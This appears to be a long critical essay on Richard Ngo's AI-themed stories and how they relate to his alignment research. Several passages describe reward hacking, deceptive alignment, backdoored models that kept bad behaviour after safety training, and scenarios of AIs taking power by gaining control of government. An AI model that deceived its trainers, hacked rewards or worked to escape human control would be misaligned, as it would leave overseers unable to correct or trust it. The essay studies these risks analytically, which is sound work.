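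On the third morning he hears the same explanation, but then, in a red flash, he sees a woman in a red dress and hears a whisper, "Don't trust them. Don't tell them the truth." He tells Travis he will help and doesn't mention the whisper. An AI tutor spends a day revising property law with him, and the next day a woman named Felicity asks him about strange cases, such as whether taking someone's spare body is theft or kidnapping. Then he wakes remembering a day of contract law instead, and Felicity asks whether a dead man's copy has to honour his contracts. When he asks what comes next, she mentions that her team is running him in parallel, with only about five thousand of some fifty thousand copies to go. In his anger, he blurts out what the woman in red told him. The team realises that the other side may have tampered with its witness and ruined all the testimony, and Travis terminates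 him again.

He next wakes in a burning house, climbs out of a window and falls. A man named Travis beats him with a baseball bat for wasting centuries of computing time. Travis is the lawyer himself, revived earlier and heavily altered, and he rages that he will go down in history as the man "betrayed by his own past self". Travis then tries honesty with the next copy, telling him about the tampering and admitting that no human could ever detect his lies. The lawyer sees that Travis is exhausted and agrees to testify.

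In the last scene, the lawyer wakes each day to watch the trial. AIs run almost everything, and humans survive on what an old treaty left them. The court has to decide whether some AI thefts from human territory broke that treaty, whose terms have become hopelessly vague as the world has changed. Dozens of copies of Travis argue the human side before AI judges known for their fairness. The lawyer has seen the recording of his own torture but still hopes Travis wins, and he feels guilty about the computing time his lie used up.

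The lawyer's wariness survives almost every restart. He checks badges, looks for motives and notices when someone is managing him. Whether he lies or testifies honestly depends on how Travis has just treated him. Travis expected loyalty, having forgotten how disorienting it was to be revived, and he admits he has changed too much to remember what he used to be like. Travis's contempt is therefore poor evidence about the lawyer's worth. The love at the end of *The Gentle Romance* deserves some of the same suspicion, although its hero has much better access to his past.

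The treaty court values the lawyer because he is close to the people who lived when the treaty was written, and it throws out testimony from witnesses whom either side has influenced too much. That rule would count against the hero of *The Gentle Romance*, because an AI spent years coaching him to be kind to himself and his final verdict is an example of that kindness. People accept similar verdicts after therapy, but they can usually check them against what friends and family have seen.

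Copies are also central to *Lentando*, one of the book's three new stories. Its future resembles that of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, and both titles are musical terms, *lentando* for slowing down and *accelerando* for speeding up. Liza is a "zero-knowledge" consultant, a term from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that something is true without revealing anything else. Presumably, a copy of her studies a client's secrets, reports only the answer and is then deleted. According to NetGalley, what her deleted copies knew adds up to a secret dangerous enough to upset the world order. In *The Biggest Short*, reputation traders get rich but struggle to protect their own reputations. In *Kuhn's Ladder*, a simulated utopia has glitches that seem designed to stay hidden. The title seems to refer to the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that anomalies build up until scientists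 abandon a theory.

### A narrator built to be replaced

The narrator of *Succession* is an AI aboard one of the millions of probes that a posthuman civilisation has sent out to turn distant galaxies into places where its descendants can live. The AI never has to decide whether to change, because its designers made that decision long before it arrived. Ngo labels the five chapters V1 to V5, like software releases, and begins the story with a few lines of verse about someone shelling pistachios, using a half-shell from each nut to open the next.

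V1 has travelled for tens of millions of years. It has burned almost all its fuel to slow down but is still moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light. To lose more speed, it fires its engines while passing close to the galaxy's central black hole, since a rocket gets more out of its fuel deep in a gravitational field. Fewer than half of such passes succeed. V1 weighs a few hundred kilograms when it lands on a rocky planet, where it starts making copies of itself from local materials. The first copy takes several years. The copies build a telescope to receive software that was too large to carry, including a far more intelligent mind.

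That mind, V2, takes the planets apart and siphons matter from the star to convert into antimatter fuel for new probes. Stopping one kilogram of probe at its destination takes half a billion kilograms of antimatter. V2 could halve the energy needed by flying the probes slower by a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, but it calculates that this would delay them by millennia. That is correct, since the delay over the story's typical jump of 50 million light years is about 5,000 years. V2 keeps launching probes for 100,000 years, until it receives a signal from aliens.

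Its makers had prepared for this too. When it installs the next upgrade, it feels its motivations turn towards the single goal of preparing the galaxy for the aliens. The upgraded version, V3, fills a solar system with computers the size of small moons. The aliens will have to run their minds on hardware built by a stranger, so they send blueprints that they have studied well enough to spot tampering. V3 thinks it could get around the precautions if it had more time, but it doesn't, so it builds what they ask for, and the aliens get exactly half of the computers.

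V4 is a successor built to negotiate. The two civilisations agree on a border and rule out the parts of each other's cultures that they find most abhorrent, and they plan to consider later whether to become one species. They also pool their research on acausal trade, an idea from decision theory in which two parties who can never communicate still cooperate, because each can work out what the other would do in return. They hope to make such deals with minds in other universes, so they simulate every set of physical laws that might allow life. The posthumans had missed one case that the aliens found, a space of seven large dimensions where minds could plausibly evolve.

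Over millions of years, newer agents take over the work until the narrator no longer understands enough to help. But everyone still wants to hear about first contact, so it upgrades itself one last time, to V5, adding social skills, storytelling skills and "even a proper personality". V5 is briefly the biggest celebrity in the galaxy, and spends most of its time playing games about colonising galaxies. By then it has given up its mission and its usefulness, but it still has its memories and a "restless hunger for growth", and has gained the satisfaction of belonging somewhere.

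LessWrong readers questioned the engineering. One argued that a probe could easily carry all the early software, because a gram of DNA stores a billion terabytes. Ngo said the telescope was probably a mistake, then adopted another reader's suggestion that it is there to receive improvements discovered after launch. Someone else noticed that the characters compute endlessly but never run an experiment, which Ngo called partly deliberate and partly a blind spot.

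One reader had a more basic complaint, that the story shows two "Clippies" (slang for AIs that turn everything into paperclips) colliding, with both civilisations expanding for the sake of expanding. Others replied that the expansion is for the minds who will live in those galaxies. The arrival of trillions of colonists supports that reply, but the probe never considers the question. Its makers can rewrite what it wants by sending a file, so its contentment at the end is little evidence of whether its life was good. It also gains a personality and the ability to tell stories only as V5. If V5 is the narrator, it added the wry, companionable voice of the earlier chapters later, and perhaps also the impression that one person lived through all five.

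## How the stories relate to Ngo's nonfiction on AI risk

In *Succession*, the makers of the probe reliably rewrite a neural network's goals, which nobody can do with real networks. A paper that Ngo co-wrote while at OpenAI explains why this inability could become dangerous.

### Misaligned goals

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) restates older arguments about misaligned AI in terms of modern machine learning. Earlier writers had mostly reasoned about idealised rational agents or discussed neural networks only informally. The paper describes a hypothetical company that trains one large network on a great deal of data, then fine-tunes it with reinforcement learning from human feedback on many computer tasks until it becomes an AGI. It appeared a couple of months before ChatGPT, and later versions added newer evidence.

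Their argument starts with the fact that human feedback rewards an AI for looking good to its supervisors, which is not quite the same as being good. In an early experiment, researchers tried to teach a claw to grab a ball, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Supervisors can usually spot and penalise such crude cases, but a model may also know that it is a machine learning system and what its supervisors look for. Ngo and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions about such matters. A model with this knowledge could hack only when it expects nobody to notice, and it would also learn from each penalty which tricks people miss.

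A model could do all this without having a goal beyond its current task, so the three next consider what goals it might learn. They count an AI as having a goal if it consistently picks actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured outcome. Training does not settle which outcome that is. In one toy environment, agents earned rewards for opening boxes with keys, which were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents kept collecting them long after they had enough for the boxes. The three expect more capable AIs to learn goals that apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations, and they think these will tend to be whatever correlated most consistently with reward. One such goal could be convincing people of things, since supervisors sometimes reward claims they wrongly believe. Others could be raising the recorded score or acquiring resources, which help with many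 tasks.

Almost any far-reaching goal is easier to achieve with money, allies and continued existence. An AI that understands its own training also has a reason to behave well for the time being. If a short-sighted AI has the wrong goal, it acts on that goal immediately, earns less reward, and training corrects it. In deceptive alignment, a far-sighted AI with the wrong goal does what the trainers want, so training leaves its goal alone, and it acts on that goal after its release. The paper ends its argument with two sketches of how such AIs might take power, either as assistants to whom people delegate more and more decisions or as inventors of new weapons. It acknowledges that many of its concepts are still informal.

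One sympathetic reviewer thought the paper's argument relied too heavily on AIs having broad goals. A man who wants to be a good father needs some money, but his goal gives him no use for all the money in the world. An AI that runs a company might have similarly limited goals, and could then be somewhat misaligned without threatening civilisation. The paper argues that broad goals are likely because a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, and because companies will want to train AIs on long projects. These reasons make broad goals plausible, but losing control of the world requires very broad ones, and the reviewer was right that the paper covers this step quickly.

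Some evidence from 2026 supports the reviewer. *Have we already lost?*, a post listing reasons for optimism, reports that a lot of further scaling has produced neither coherent agents pursuing particular goals nor deliberate sabotage inside AI companies. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though the improvement has not kept up with the stakes. This is good evidence that greater ability does not automatically bring broad misaligned goals. It is weaker evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would also behave well under observation, and models have become better at recognising tests. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well until a certain date and badly afterwards. In the largest models, this habit often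 survived safety training. The experiment shows that deception can persist once it exists, but not whether it would arise by itself.

*The King and the Golem* dramatises the last part of this argument. For a year the king's men correct every mistake they notice, a process that could teach an AI to misbehave in ways that are harder to notice, and in the garden the king fears deceptive alignment. But Ngo leaves out the middle part of the argument. The golem runs on a scroll that scholars wrote, and no reward ever shapes it, so the fable doesn't explain how it might have come to want the throne. The king suspects it mainly because courtiers scheme. Someone who knew only the fable might conclude that a powerful AI is worrying for the same reasons as a powerful stranger. The concern in the paper depends instead on how training works, so researchers can test parts of it.

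*Trojan Sky* begins even later, when AIs with aims of their own have already won. It skips training and dramatises a smaller point. Ngo and colleagues imagine an AI that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can think of enough schemes, some will be honest by its standard but not by ours. The AIs in the story search the wording of a pact for a similar loophole and find one that lets them use the satellites. The boy also resembles the agents that collected useless keys, because he works skilfully towards an end that nobody on his side intended.

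Ngo makes neither of these links in his interview with Hsu. He describes *Trojan Sky*, without naming it, as his attempt at the closest thing to zombies that could physically exist. The remark that comes nearest to the golem's story is his doubt that people will trust an AI romantic partner more as it becomes more intelligent, because past a certain point it could be fooling them and they would have no way of knowing.

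### Minds made of smaller minds

The 2022 paper says that an AI might learn conflicting goals, much as people have conflicting drives, but it says little more about this. Ngo has since made such conflicts central to his research. He told Hsu that he thinks of intelligent agents in general as systems of subagents, which model different parts of the world, want different things and form alliances. This view helps him explain why he procrastinates instead of going to bed.

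In the usual theory, an agent has beliefs and a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome, and it chooses whatever scores best on average. Ngo is looking for a "scale-free" theory, one whose principles would hold for the parts of a person, a whole person, a company and a country. His current candidate is coalitional agency, in which an agent is a group of subagents that cooperate well enough to act as one. Part of his case is that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn will get better at avoiding or winning such conflicts. If that is true of minds as well as nations, AI researchers could borrow from economics and political science.

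Ngo gave Hsu the example of polarisation. Groups in conflict often come to want the opposite of whatever the other side wants, as he thinks Republicans and Democrats do. Some psychologists describe a "shadow", a part of the mind that forms in resentment of a person's official goals. In language models, training towards one set of values can make the opposite set easier to bring out. This is called the "Waluigi effect", after the villainous double of a Nintendo character. Ngo calls the analogy loose, and there is a simpler explanation for the AI case. A model that has learned what politeness is has also learned what rudeness is, so it can be rude without having a part that opposes its training goals.

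Critics have also asked why a coalition would last, when its members could pick a leader at random and behave like a single-minded agent from then on. Suppose two subagents each value getting their own way at 10, the other's way at 0, and a compromise at 8. Tossing a coin for the leadership gives each an expected value of 5, so both should prefer the compromise. This answers the critics but does not require a new theory, because an ordinary agent that added the two scales together would also choose the compromise, which totals 16 against 10. Ngo's case depends on what he says game theory leaves out, which is that subagents' goals change as they deal with each other and that commitments bind them together. He says that good theoretical models of how groups reason do not exist yet.

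*The Gentle Romance* shows what Ngo is aiming for more clearly than his theory does so far. When the hero's wishes acquire voices, his meta-self finds compromises between them and also changes him through its coaching. The hivemind works the same way, with whole people as its parts. When it cannot agree about the stars, it separates for a while so that each member can decide, instead of appointing a leader or tossing a coin.

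The story is more optimistic than the theory, though. If pushing a mind towards some values strengthens their opposites, practicing gentleness should have left the hero with a part that resents being gentle, and the hivemind should have factions that hate each other. Instead, Ngo gives the hero's parts a good coach, and the hivemind's members separate on friendly terms.

Ngo draws one link between his fiction and this work. He told Hsu's team that the question of identity runs through both the book and his research, and that nobody knows on a technical level what an identity is. When they asked where he saw himself in the future, he said they shouldn't assume he would have only one self. His body might stay on Earth while his brain states ran in a data centre, and some core of his experience might become part of a larger AI. Yet he would refuse a teleporter that destroyed the original and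 wait for one that didn't, because he sees no reason to destroy a copy of himself in a rich future. He is more cautious than his protagonist, who lies down beside Elena and lets his body die. *Lentando* is a harder case for him, since Liza's clients presumably need her copies gone to keep their secrets, however rich the future is.

He also thinks AI partners could complement human ones, and would ideally help people find a human partner. The meta-self does this when it prompts the hero to ask Elena out.

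A theory that holds at every scale should also apply to the people who study AI. In *What just happened?*, a long post from 2026, Ngo argues that alignment researchers did much to speed up the technology they had hoped to make safe. He calls the tendency to achieve the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". At OpenAI, researchers developed training from human feedback partly as a first step towards supervising AIs on tasks too hard for people to check. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, but researchers mostly never took the later steps. A researcher from OpenAI brought the push for large language models to DeepMind. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly, although someone had to build such an assistant before anyone could align it.

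Much of the post concerns the "overhang" argument for speed, which holds that rapid progress now uses up the easy gains, so later progress will be slower and less dangerous. Ngo objects that people used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and more public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later, until they had sped up everything that might have done so. He includes himself among those who went along. Money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he accepted Altman's claim that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang until he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories. He describes such people using a scheme that Ajeya Cotra devised for AIs in training, which sorts them into saints, sycophants and schemers.

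It is hard to deny that safety researchers accelerated AI, given what they built. Their motives are harder to establish. Some readers of the series replied that improving AI was easier than aligning it, so researchers honestly trying to make AI safe could still have accelerated it. Ngo isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. He argues more firmly that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

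*Trojan Sky*, from the year before, has nearly the same plot. Shaman and the boy sincerely want a cure, but their research perfects the thing they hoped to defeat. Ngo doesn't make this comparison in the post, and it is imperfect because an enemy planted the boy's fascination, whereas Ngo blames ordinary wishes for importance and approval.

### Layers, disaster and the trouble with vivid futures

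When Hsu's team asked what the future looks like to him, Ngo described a layered one. Very strange things might happen in space while Earth remains something of a preserve for normal life, and on Earth the Amish might carry on as they are. Distant galaxies may contain nothing a person would recognise as a mind. He thinks a good future would also be layered in this way, since people could stay in whichever culture and level of technology suited them.

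He is most interested in where the layers meet, and in whether a far more capable part of the world would treat the less capable parts well. He described our treatment of animals as a small version of the problem, and elites' treatment of everyone else as an example of what not to do. He said that many of the stories carry legal systems, economic systems or individual psychology into such a world. He named no titles, but the treaty court in *The Witness* and the reputation traders in *The Biggest Short* fit the description, and *The Ants and the Grasshopper* is almost entirely about this theme. *Succession* belongs to the outermost layer.

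A layered future could also be bad. Ngo can imagine AI transforming the centres of power while most people's daily lives hardly change. Nearly everyone would then be far behind the technological frontier, and their labour would matter little to the world economy.

This is one reason he dislikes treating catastrophe as a small added risk, as Hsu proposed. Hsu argued that even an optimist should admit some chance of disaster, and that delay might be wise. Ngo basically agreed, but thought this framing assumes the world will otherwise carry on as normal. People who believe that will add a few safeguards, while people who expect upheaval will look for something more fundamental. Watered-down warnings can even lead to the wrong policy. For example, fear of terrorists with bioweapons is a reason to concentrate power, which makes it easier for an AI to seize. He also thinks people quote probabilities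 of doom largely to win allies. That may be so, but a government deciding whether to delay a project still has to weigh the chances.

In the disaster Ngo finds plausible, conflict inside the United States or China leads people to put AIs throughout the government to defeat their domestic opponents. These AIs can work on their own for long periods and are superhuman at persuasion and hacking. They come to control most important policies, human oversight shrinks, and new policies push people out of the economy. There may be no single moment when humanity loses control. The AIs in charge might be kind but unwilling to trust humans, or they might be cruel. They could force people to do whatever work they had not yet automated, and might eventually kill many of them. Ngo suspects that such internal divisions will be harder to overcome than the rivalry between the two countries, whose interests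 he thinks clash less than people suppose.

This resembles the assistants in the 2022 paper, except that people now hand over power because they want to beat each other. The stories mostly leave that out. Hsu, in *Dreamers and Doomers*, describes the book as exploring the psychological and sociological effects of advanced AI, and it has much less about how governments lose power. The golem story comes closest, since the golem makes the kingdom rich and helps officers enforce the law before it gets near the crown. But the king answers to nobody, and he decides in one evening. *The Witness* takes place long after humans have lost most of their power, and the hero of *The Gentle Romance* reaches utopia without any government appearing in the story. A loss of control with no decisive moment is hard to turn into a short story, which may be why Ngo described it in an interview instead.

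That kind of selection is behind a well-known objection to learning about the future from fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, made it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He argued that people start from *The Terminator* when they think about AI, even though they know it is fiction, and then adjust too little. A writer also has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can assign a probability to each. The objection applies to Ngo with some force, because his readers praise his realism and know where he has worked. Someone moved by *The Gentle Romance* could easily conclude that a slow, voluntary merger with machines is likely.

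Defenders of fiction can answer that writing a story forces the writer to spell out vague assumptions. The reviewer who criticised the 2022 paper wished it had included some stories, and so wrote one. In it, AIs with modest local goals gradually take over the work of companies. For this to end in disaster, the reviewer had to add the assumption that competition pushes firms to hand their planning to ever more unified AIs, which readers who doubt the ending can now dispute directly.

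Ngo's disagreement with Yudkowsky supports this answer, although he doesn't apply it to fiction. He thinks Yudkowsky's central warning, to be extremely careful about building anything smarter than yourself, is very hard to rebut but too abstract to rely on heavily. He told one of Hsu's colleagues that Yudkowsky reasons as though the possible hypotheses were already known and only needed probabilities, when the hard part is thinking of them. A story can suggest a new hypothesis, but it gives no reason to think the hypothesis is likely, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to anyone who treats a story as evidence.

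How well fiction exposes assumptions depends on which details the writer fills in. Ngo had to depict the glitchers in *Trojan Sky*, and doing so revealed that their clumsiness was implausible. In *The Gentle Romance*, he never explains why the AIs stay on people's side, which is the problem the 2022 paper is about. A reader caught up in the love story may not notice the omission.
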